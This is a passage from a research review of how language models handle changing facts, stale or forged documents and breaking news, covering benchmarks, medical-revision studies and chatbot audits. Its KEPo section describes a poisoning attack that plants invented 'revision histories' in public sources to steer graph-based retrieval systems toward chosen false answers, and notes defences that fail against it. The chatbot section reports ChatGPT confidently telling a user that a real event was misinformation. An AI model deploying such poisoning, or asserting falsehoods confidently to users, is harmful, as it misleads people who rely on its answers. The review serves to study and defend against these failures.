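The tool then tests reading separately by having the original model answer again with only the correct pages. If the answer is still wrong, the tool labels the failure *interpretation*, such as misreading a table. If the answer is right, the model tries once more with the correct pages mixed in with everything the search had returned. If it now fails, the tool labels the failure *distraction*, because the model can read the evidence but chooses wrongly when other pages are included. Two PhD students checked 94 failures by hand and agreed closely with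 the tool (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

The models failed more often in reading pages than in searching for them. Among the reviewed failures of GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved a fault after retrieval and 27.8% a fault in the query or the search results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Each model's shares add up to more than 100% because, when a search fails, the tool supplies the missing pages and still tests the reading. Distraction errors were more common than interpretation errors, although interpretation errors became more common on harder questions.

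These proportions probably depend on the questions. Sixty-four of the 144 come from SealQA, where each question was rewritten until leading models consistently failed it. Such questions are likely to have confusing search results, so ordinary users may see fewer distraction errors.

Search quality still matters a lot. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. It scored 48.6% without search, so poor search results can make a model do worse than it would from memory alone.

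The answer keys had also gone out of date. When the researchers checked them by hand, 76% of the errors they found were answers that had changed since the keys were written, and in another 10% the cited page no longer supported the answer. An outdated key can cause a model to be marked wrong for accepting a genuine update. Hu and colleagues excluded these cases when they traced failures.

### When the newest page is always right

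The researchers wanted a benchmark with documents that never change so they could study distraction under fixed conditions. In the two closest existing benchmarks, LongSeal and HoH-QA, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could score well by picking the newest document regardless of its content.

A model that learned this shortcut would handle Soto's move correctly if the competing pages were old profiles from his time in San Diego. It would also accept the invented move to the White Sox if the forger dated the fake report a day after the real one. Such benchmarks measure how well a model discards outdated information, but not whether it can reject a fabricated update.

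Hu and colleagues therefore built their own test from the same 144 questions, using four kinds of misleading documents. Their example is about the record for most Album of the Year Grammys.

| Document | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Found real pages older than the correct one | Before February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea share the record with four wins |
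| Off-topic, usually newer | Found real pages that answer a slightly different question | In 2026, Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Republished | Gave an old page a new date and an unreliable source | The same claim about Coyne and Ghenea, now dated 2026 |
| Fabricated | Had a language model change a few words of the correct page | John Hanes holds the record with six wins |

The off-topic pages can mislead a model that always prefers the newest page, because they are true and recent but answer the wrong question. For example, a count of wins among artists leaves out sound engineers, who also receive the award. The republished pages more closely resemble the trick website owners use to make old pages look new.

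The fabricated pages are the hardest to detect from the text. The language model that wrote them could replace only names or numbers, and the researchers rejected versions that differed too much from the original. The publication date also stays the same. A fabricated page can therefore match the correct one in style, layout and date, much as the invented paragraphs of Wallat and colleagues matched the true ones.

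### What each sort of distraction costs

The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, all with reasoning on and web search off. Every setting included the correct pages. The researchers also aimed to include up to 20 misleading documents in each setting, so the settings differ mainly in the kinds of documents, not the number.

| Documents supplied with the question | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
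|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-topic pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With republished and fabricated pages too, sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same documents, sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered only 70.8% of the questions correctly when given only the correct pages, so some of them are hard to answer even from perfect evidence. Outdated pages lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points. Adding off-topic pages raised the loss to 15.3 points, and adding republished and fabricated pages raised it to 27.8. With the web addresses hidden, the loss was 36.8 points, nearly six times the loss from outdated pages alone.

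Neither the number of documents nor their order seems to explain this. In a side test on 64 of the questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with five outdated pages and 57.8% with twenty. Putting the correct page at the beginning, middle or end changed its score by only about three points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The republished pages and the fabricated ones appear together in both settings that include either, so the results can't show whether a false date or a false claim does more harm.

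The prompt probably made the republished pages more effective. It told the models that the documents would give conflicting values because the fact changes over time, and that they should use the document dates to find the latest value that still held. It did not mention that documents might be unreliable. A model that followed the prompt would often be wrong when an old page had a new date.

Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable. When the sources are hidden, the model might see one correct page and five near-copies that name somebody else. Hu and colleagues allowed the five copies to share the same wrong answer, so choosing the most common answer could also fail. Two annotators identified the correct answer in all 30 questions they checked, but the researchers acknowledge that the machine-made documents may have left some of the other questions without an identifiable answer.

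The small number of questions also limits the precision of the results. Each of the 144 questions is worth 0.7 points, and the nine-point gap between GPT-5.4-mini's scores with outdated pages alone and with off-topic pages added has a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 16.7 points. The losses from the republished and fabricated pages are much too large to be due to chance. Larger systems might resist these pages better, but the researchers left them out because testing one could cost nearly $900. The questions cover facts that change over days or weeks, not prices that change by the minute.

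### Swapping the labels

To measure how much the models relied on dates and sources, the researchers swapped these labels between correct and misleading documents without changing the text. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. In the setting with republished and fabricated pages, swapping the web domains lowered it by 23.6 points.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge evidence by surface signals instead of content. That criticism is only partly fair, because the prompt told the models to order values by date, so a model that gave the old answer after a date swap was following its instructions. The loss of 7.3 points is surprisingly small, perhaps because many pages also mention dates in their text.

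Relying on the source is even easier to defend. The wording of a fabricated page may not show that it is false, so the source may be the only thing that distinguishes it from the correct page. The swap put a trustworthy site's address on a forgery, and a real forger would find that as hard as changing the Mets' own roster.

The sources in TREK are far easier to judge than real ones. The researchers gave the republished and fabricated pages made-up domains with names such as "totally real news" and "definitely not fake", partly so that nobody would mistake them for genuine reports. Models still did badly when they could see these names. Real forgers choose names that resemble a local newspaper's, so seeing the web address would help less if a model can spot only absurd names.

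*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) offers some evidence that models have consistent preferences among sources. It tested 13 models on documents that contradict each other and measured how attributing a claim to a particular type of source changed the probability of each answer. The models largely preferred the same sources. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, which means the models mistakenly counted copies as independent reports. The paper proposes a method that reduces this effect while keeping the models' original ranking of sources.

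### Filtering documents before answering

The TREK researchers also compared three ways of processing the documents before the model answers. One was a reranker that multiplies each document's relevance score by a weight for its age,

weight = 2^(−(*d*/365)²),

where *d* is the number of days between the document's date and the end of the year in question. A page dated three years before that point has a weight of 1/512. If somebody republishes it with a date of 1 October in the year in question, *d* is 91 and the weight rises to about 0.96. The reranker gave GPT-5.4-mini 40.3% with republished and fabricated pages present and sources shown, slightly worse than the 43.1% it reached by reading everything.

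A second method had the model write each document's candidate answer and supporting passage, then compare the answers. It did no better overall, with 35.4% in the same setting.

Filtering worked better, with the model first removing documents it judged irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy and then answering from the rest. With sources shown, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. With sources hidden, both models reached 43.1%, a gain of eight or nine points. All these scores are well below the roughly 70% that the models achieve when given only the correct pages.

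Hu and colleagues conclude from this that reasoning models can judge evidence better than they do without being asked. The gain may also have come from the filtering prompt's mention of untrustworthy information, which no other prompt included. Adding one sentence about unreliable documents to the ordinary prompt might have produced part of the gain without an extra step, but the study did not test this.

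When nobody had planted anything and the pages were just outdated or off-topic, filtering lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 55.6% to 52.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 61.8% to 58.3%. These drops are only four and five questions, so they may be chance. But a real effect is plausible, because a filter can discard the correct page, which the model then can't recover in the second step.

Something like this may have happened to GLM-4.7-Flash on a larger scale, although the paper gives two sets of figures. In its main results, filtering lowered the model's score from 34.8% to 19.8% when sources were shown and from 28.6% to 18.9% when they were hidden. Its appendix gives the filtered scores as 41.4% and 36.4%, which would make filtering an improvement. The scores for the three groups of questions support the lower pair, since weighting them by the number of questions gives about 24% and 21%. On the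 64 SealQA questions, filtering cut the model's score from 16.7% to 1.6% with sources shown and from 15.6% to 4.7% with sources hidden. When the model was given only outdated pages, filtering raised its score by about four points.

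## Claims that research or official advice has been revised

News of Soto's move to the Mets describes a change in the world, but a report that doctors now advise against a treatment usually describes a change in the evidence. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms, a model that accepts the report about the treatment revises its beliefs rather than updating them.

Whether a fact can change is a poor guide to whether a model should accept a claim that research has been revised. For example, whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children doesn't depend on the year, apart from the effect of growing bacterial resistance, so a model has good reason to class the answer as stable. In 2011 the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that reviews medical research, concluded that larger and better trials were needed to answer the question. In 2019 it concluded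 that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. A model should reject a paragraph that moves Soto's birthplace to Havana, but if it rejected every document that contradicted its memory of a stable fact, it would also reject the 2019 review.

The drug's effect stays the same, but reviewers can change their conclusions about it, and a parent asking about the drug needs the current conclusion. The useful rate is therefore how often experts change their conclusions. Because these changes do happen, invented corrections are also easier to believe. A genuine correction typically mentions an old view, a newer study, a date and an institution, but an invented one can too, and a model whose training ended before that date can't tell from memory whether the study exists.

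### How often reviewers change their verdicts

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduced MedRevQA, a dataset of 16,501 questions drawn from the abstracts of Cochrane's reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's stated objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 questions with their verdicts and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

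Most of the reviews have no later version, but 4,379 of them form 1,535 groups in which later reviews address the same question again. The verdict changed in 512 groups, and the questions from those groups make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA. The annotators checked and corrected all of its verdicts by hand.

Reviewers thus changed their verdict on a third of the questions they returned to. The groups contain 2,844 follow-up reviews, so at least 18% of follow-ups brought a new verdict. If this rate replaces *p* in the earlier odds calculation, a report of a changed Cochrane verdict needs far less support than a report of a new birthplace. But the rate applies only to questions reviewers have reopened, and they probably reopen the ones with new evidence. Across all 13,657 questions in the dataset, only 3.7% have a changed verdict.

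The most common of these changes was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, and the number of questions with too little evidence fell from 237 to 160. A genuine revision therefore often fills a gap without contradicting an earlier finding. Reversals of firm findings are less common, so a report of one deserves somewhat more doubt.

### What models remember of revised advice

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models closed-book for a verdict on each of the 512 questions. They scored the answers once against the old verdicts and once against the newest, using macro F1. For each of the three verdicts, this measure combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the three results. A perfect score is 100.

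| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against newest verdicts | Answers that gave the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

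Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, and the researchers conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge to some extent. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 against either set, which is roughly what these models scored. The models may not have known most of the verdicts. Their written explanations are better evidence, since they often cited reviews many years old.

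The training cutoff doesn't explain the low scores, since the researchers put the models' cutoffs in 2023 and most of the newest verdicts date from before then. The researchers suggest that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. The developers of OLMo 2 publish its training text, and the titles of older reviews do appear there more often than those of newer ones.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between versions of clinical guidelines, using a format that separates outdated knowledge from ignorance. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and the two wrong answers together only 2.9%. If its errors had been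 guesses, it would have chosen the two wrong answers about twice as often as the outdated one. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same tendency less strongly, choosing the outdated advice 25.3% of the time and the wrong answers 14.0%.

These models sometimes give superseded advice, but when a question asked what the older guideline had recommended and named its year, their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for current advice. They could reproduce some of the old recommendations but didn't reliably match each one to the period when it applied.

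### Revised advice in the prompt

In a small test, Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each question. This raised the F1 scores of five models by 3.2 to 16.2 points, but none scored above 42.2. The low scores may be partly due to the search, since the first result may not be the newest review.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, extracted 1,709 changes from successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, so the models did not have to search for it. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

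| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and found a similar gap. They judged that 277 recognised the change and 156 included all of it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were also clinically wrong.

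The models rarely repeated outdated advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, which accounts for at most a seventh of its incomplete answers. More often, a model left out a condition, misstated the strength of a recommendation, or applied the advice to the wrong patients. Incomplete answers were also more common when the new recommendation was long, so part of the problem may be ordinary difficulty in reproducing details. When told to put the revised evidence first, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 4.3% of answers, but its share of complete answers rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

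A model can also change too much. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a revised cancer-screening guideline that redefined which people are at high risk but kept the same next step for patients with a clear ultrasound scan and a normal blood marker. A model that changes its advice for those patients because the guideline is new is over-updating. This violates Aravanis's condition that news about one thing must leave unrelated things alone.

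All the revisions in Zeng and colleagues' test are genuine, so models that recognise over 90% of them may be good at reading guidelines, or may follow any document that describes itself as the newer version.

### Invented histories in a knowledge graph

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forged revisions on *graph-based retrieval-augmented generation*. In such a system, a language model extracts people, things and relations from the documents. Software links them in a *knowledge graph* and groups closely linked items into communities. For each question, it retrieves parts of this graph for the answering model instead of just the passages that resemble the question.

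The attacker in this study can add text to a source the system collects from, such as a public website, and can ask the system questions, but can't see its database or its model's weights. The attacker wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question.

Earlier attacks mostly planted text that asserts the wrong answer. This works well when the model reads the text directly, but in a graph the text has few links to genuine material on the subject, so it forms a small, isolated cluster that the search ranks low. KEPo instead plants an invented history in which people once accepted the true answer and later findings replaced it. Because the history mentions the true answer, the software links the false claim to genuine facts, and a search that finds those facts tends to find the false claim too. The history also dates the false claim last, so the answering model may take it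 for current knowledge.

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with *conditional perplexity*,

C-PPL(*Y*|*X*) = *p*(*Y*|*X*)^(−1/|*Y*|),

where *p*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability that a language model gives to text *Y* after text *X*, and |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. It measures how surprising the text is per token. A flat contradiction of a known fact is surprising. The researchers show that adding a history lowers the perplexity if the history is more predictable than the bare claim, and if the claim is almost certain to follow once the history has led up to it. Both conditions are assumptions, though plausible ones.

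Low perplexity does not make a claim more likely to be true. Adding a history to a false claim makes the text easier to predict word by word, but the claim and its history together can't be more likely to be true than the claim alone, because the history could also be false.

### How often the invented histories worked

The researchers compared KEPo with three earlier attacks on questions from three collections: little-known fiction from before the twentieth century, cancer guidelines, and MuSiQue, which has general questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. The table gives the average success rate over the collections, in percent. Global search ranks whole communities in the graph, while local search ranks individual items and links.

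| Retrieval system | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAG-Poison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary retrieval without a graph | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

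KEPo beat the next best attack by 7.5 to 18.1 points in the graph-based systems. Much of this lead seems to come from the history. Removing it from the planted text cut success on the fiction questions with LightRAG from 50.7% to 29.3% in global search and from 63.3% to 36.6% in local search.

In ordinary retrieval, all four attacks succeeded about 80% of the time. Planted texts that described a change were no more persuasive there than the others, so describing a change may mainly help the false claim reach the answering model. The answering models accepted most of what they received, whether or not it described a change, much as the models in WikiRecentChanges did.

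The fiction questions also show that a fact's stability gives little protection. The plot of a published novel can't change, yet KEPo succeeded on 70.3% of these questions in GraphRAG's local search, compared with 63.2% of the questions about cancer guidelines, which do change. The models probably knew little about these obscure books that could contradict the forgery.

Three standard defences barely reduced KEPo's success rate. One rewords the user's question, another tells the model to ignore commands in retrieved text, and the third scans that text for suspicious patterns. In GraphRAG's global search, the success rate fell from 41.6% to between 41.0% and 41.5% on the fiction questions, and from 43.3% to between 42.9% and 43.2% on the cancer questions. These defences target planted keywords and commands, which an invented history doesn't need. None of them checks whether the finding that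 supposedly replaced the old one exists.

Real attacks would have lower success rates than these, because the planted text would first have to get into the collection. The experiment also doesn't test the systems on genuine revisions, so it can't show whether a system that resisted KEPo would also ignore a new cancer guideline.

### Support that is hard to refute

A forged revision usually cites support, such as a study or an expert. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much invented support of this kind sways a model. It used 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 wrote from real news articles in eight fields, including health, politics and sport. A third were plain falsehoods, a third mixed true and false details, and a third were subtle distortions. The claims are not specifically about revised findings, but a forged revision could rely on the same kind of support.

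GPT-4.1 also wrote three pieces of evidence for each claim, then repeatedly criticised and rewrote them to make them more credible. Each model rated its belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table gives the average ratings for the subtle distortions.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts of evidence | After three rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
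| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts, which read like casual social media comments, had little effect and sometimes made models more sceptical. The rewritten evidence raised belief by 1.3 to 2.0 points. Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

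Rewriting made the evidence look more like a genuine report. The share of pieces that mention a date or time rose from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share that name one of five well-known news organisations rose from 0.8% to 26.5%. A forger can easily add such details, as the republished pages in TREK also show. The study can't isolate the effect of these details because rewriting also made other changes, such as removing statements that conflicted with common knowledge.

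People would probably struggle with this evidence too. Two misinformation experts, asked not to use search engines, rated 200 pieces of it and gave 89.5% a credibility score of at least 3 out of 5. It is also partly reasonable for a model to believe a claim more after reading consistent evidence that it can't check, but the scale counts any increase in belief as an error because every claim in the dataset is false.

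Belief also depended on the subject. After the rewritten evidence, GPT-5 rated subtle distortions at 3.21 in health and 4.08 in sport. Wan and colleagues think this is because developers train models to be more careful about health. Another possibility is that models have learned more medicine that contradicts a false health claim, whereas a false sports result may contradict nothing they have learned.

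### From belief to advice

The researchers then tested whether these beliefs affect the models' advice. They picked 800 claims that GPT-5 had recognised as false before reading fabricated evidence but misjudged afterwards, and had GPT-5 write a practical question about each one, such as whether to get a vaccine. The evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, and often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice.

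The 29% figure covers only claims on which GPT-5's judgment had already flipped, so the share across all claims could be lower. In the other 71% of these cases, GPT-5 accepted a falsehood but its advice stayed much the same. A change in stated belief is therefore an imperfect measure of the harm a forgery does.

To counter such evidence, Wan and colleagues propose *Deceptive Intent Shielding*. A second model reads each piece of evidence, describes how it might influence the reader, and puts a warning in front of it. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's belief in the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81, and Qwen-turbo's (with reasoning) from 4.05 to 2.71. Warnings from other models helped less. GPT-5's belief fell only to 3.37 when it wrote the warnings itself and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B wrote them. GPT-4.1's warnings may have worked best because it had also written the evidence.

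The method may make models doubt true claims as well as false ones. Its prompt calls for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, and genuine evidence for a true claim does that too, so Cochrane's 2019 review of antibiotics for children could receive the same warning as a forgery. The researchers tested the method only on false claims, so they couldn't measure how often it makes models reject true ones.

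## Chatbots with web search and breaking news

Commercial chatbots have publicly rejected true claims and repeated invented ones. They can search the web but don't always do so, and on the day of a big event a search may still return pages from the week before.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and flew its president, Nicolás Maduro, out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the capture on social media hours later, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, then asked several chatbots about it.

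In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the answers Barrett received. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, a search engine built around language models, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

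Marcus blames the training cutoff. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time. If ChatGPT answered without searching, its latest information on Maduro was probably at least four months old. Perplexity's "as of late 2025" suggests instead that its search returned pages from before the attack and the model treated them as current. Neither answer is enough to establish which of these happened, but Marcus notes that accurate reports were already online when Barrett asked.

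Some initial doubt was reasonable. A model whose training data shows Maduro in office might, for example, assign a probability of 0.0001 to the United States seizing him within four months. By the earlier formula, one report with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises that only to 0.005, but four such independent reports raise it to 0.998. The first stories about the capture probably all relied on Trump's announcement, so they were not fully independent. Still, a forger would find it very hard to plant the same story with Reuters, the Associated Press and *The New York Times* on one morning, so a search that returned their reports would have settled the question.

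Without such a search, the chatbots should have said they had no information on the past few months. Instead, both told the user that the claim was false and probably came from misinformation, which they could have known only by reading that day's news.

Some misinformation about the capture spread that day. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight, examined viral pictures that supposedly showed armed guards escorting him across an airfield. A watermark detector showed that some were made with Google's AI tools, and the US government had released no official pictures of him in custody. A model that correctly identified the photographs as fake could easily have gone on to reject the capture too, which would be a mistake because people also fake pictures of real events.

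Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's account and found that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem. He believes AI companies employ many people to correct such errors one at a time. It is also possible that ChatGPT searched the web for Marcus but not for Barrett. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces another user's long argument with ChatGPT over the same event, so Barrett was not the only user to get the denial.

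### A hot dog championship that never took place

The opposite error came to light in February 2026, when Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an invented article about himself on his own website. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) summarises his account. The article called him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists and cited a contest he had made up, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. He also made up some of the rivals he listed, and the others were real journalists who had given him permission.

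The article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were confidently repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

Unlike most of the forgeries in the earlier experiments, Germain's trick had no older answer to override. The models had presumably learned nothing about how many hot dogs technology journalists can eat. Few other pages covered the topic, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for it is a flat line, which makes the subject easy to dominate. The test therefore shows that chatbots will repeat a single unsupported page about an obscure subject, but not that a single page could have persuaded them that Soto had left the Mets, since hundreds of articles would contradict it.

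There were still reasons to doubt the page. Germain wrote it about himself, and would have written the same words whether or not he had won anything, so it was almost no evidence that he had won (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). An international championship should also have left some trace elsewhere, such as an organiser's website or a story in a local paper. A chatbot could at least have named Germain's own site as its source.

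ChatGPT rejected the true claim about Maduro, which the world's main news organisations had reported, and less than two months later accepted the false hot dog claim from a personal website. Most likely, it read no current news in the first case but read the relevant page in the second. Claude avoided both errors, but two questions are too few to rank the chatbots.

### Fewer refusals, more false answers

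NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested chatbots before and after they gained live web search. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports the results for the ten largest. In August 2024, they declined to answer 31% of prompts about false news claims. A year later they declined none, but repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, about double the earlier rate.

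The repeat rate in 2024 must therefore have been about 17%. If every answer was a refusal, a repetition or a debunking, the chatbots debunked about half of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. By this estimate, as refusals fell, the share of false answers rose slightly more than the share of correct ones. Web search may not have caused all of this, because developers also replaced the underlying models during the year and the false claims in the news changed.

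Perplexity debunked every claim in the 2024 test but repeated 46.67% of the claims in the 2025 test. Claude repeated 10% and Gemini 16.67%. All the published percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 answers per chatbot, so Claude's 10% would be three answers.

Many of the false claims reached the chatbots through copies published across many websites. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim. A model that counted each article as separate evidence would be very confident in these claims.

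According to the same document, NewsGuard's prompts imitate three kinds of user. One asks innocently, one asks leading questions to get support for a false claim, and one wants help producing propaganda. NewsGuard says all three exist, but ordinary users who ask neutral questions probably get false answers less often than the combined rate indicates.

### Two audits from August 2026

By the summer of 2026, chatbots seemed to have improved, at least on state propaganda. The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the test and one of its questions. In June, Russian forces shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts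 blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot caught the false premise.

NPR put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, collecting 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results, and the 62 AI summaries that appeared with those results. The chatbots debunked the false narrative in about three quarters of their answers and failed to challenge it in 12, or 6.7%. The remaining answers, roughly 33, neither debunked the narrative nor counted as failures.

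The search engines failed on 18 of the 120 pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information. This standard is lenient, since a reader might click only the false links on a page that passed, but the chatbots still did better than the search engines.

The AI summaries debunked most of the narratives but failed more often than the ordinary links. Results varied widely by company. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Summaries in Microsoft's Bing appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, and DuckDuckGo's results were in between. Microsoft responded that it grounds its answers in search results, but that does little to prevent errors when the results are false.

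Google objected that many of the answers NPR marked as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The second objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda, but it matters less for judging how a product responds to questions about false reports.

A chatbot's answer can be wrong even when it cites a well-known publication. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A user who saw the magazine's name in the answer would have had good reason to believe it. If a chatbot accepts a copied logo, a forger doesn't need to break into the trusted site.

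Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a less favourable analysis two days before NPR's story. For five months, Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok neutral questions about false claims and fake content circulating online, both before and after publishing its own fact checks. The subjects included wars, AI-generated images and quarrels in the royal family. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, some of them after it had published a correction.

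The two results look contradictory, but the tests differed in almost every respect.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 30 narratives that three governments had promoted | False claims and fake content circulating online |
| Wording | Questions based on the falsehood, such as why Ukraine bombed the monastery | Neutral questions |
| Timing | Claims from December 2025 to July 2026, with results published on 30 August | Before and after each fact check, over five months |
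| Products | Six chatbots and four search engines | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, through the interfaces that software developers use |
| Result | 12 failures in 180 chatbot answers | 39 major errors |

Comparing the 39 errors with NPR's 6.7% would require the total number of answers. A model accessed through an API may also behave differently from the consumer app, for example if the developer has not turned on web search.

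Timing probably explains much of the difference. Some of NPR's narratives were eight months old, so there had been time for fact-checkers to publish on them and for search engines to index the results. Full Fact asked some of its questions before it had published anything on the claim. Abu-Fadel also cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers have not yet addressed a breaking story in its first hours or days, whether it is true or false.

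The wording of a question may also matter, because a shocking false premise may alert a model to propaganda, while a neutral question about a picture contains no such clue.

An audit's result also depends on how it counts refusals. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't make them believe the falsehood, so the Chinese chatbots spread false claims less than 53% of the time.

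Neither August audit can detect the mistake that ChatGPT made about Maduro. NPR's 30 questions all came from false narratives, so a chatbot that answered every one with "that didn't happen" would have had a perfect score. A reply like the one ChatGPT gave Barrett would do well on such a test, since it rejected the premise, blamed misinformation and suggested how the user had been misled. To measure both how often chatbots accept false claims and how often they reject true ones, an audit would also need to include surprising events that really happened.

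### The same question every day

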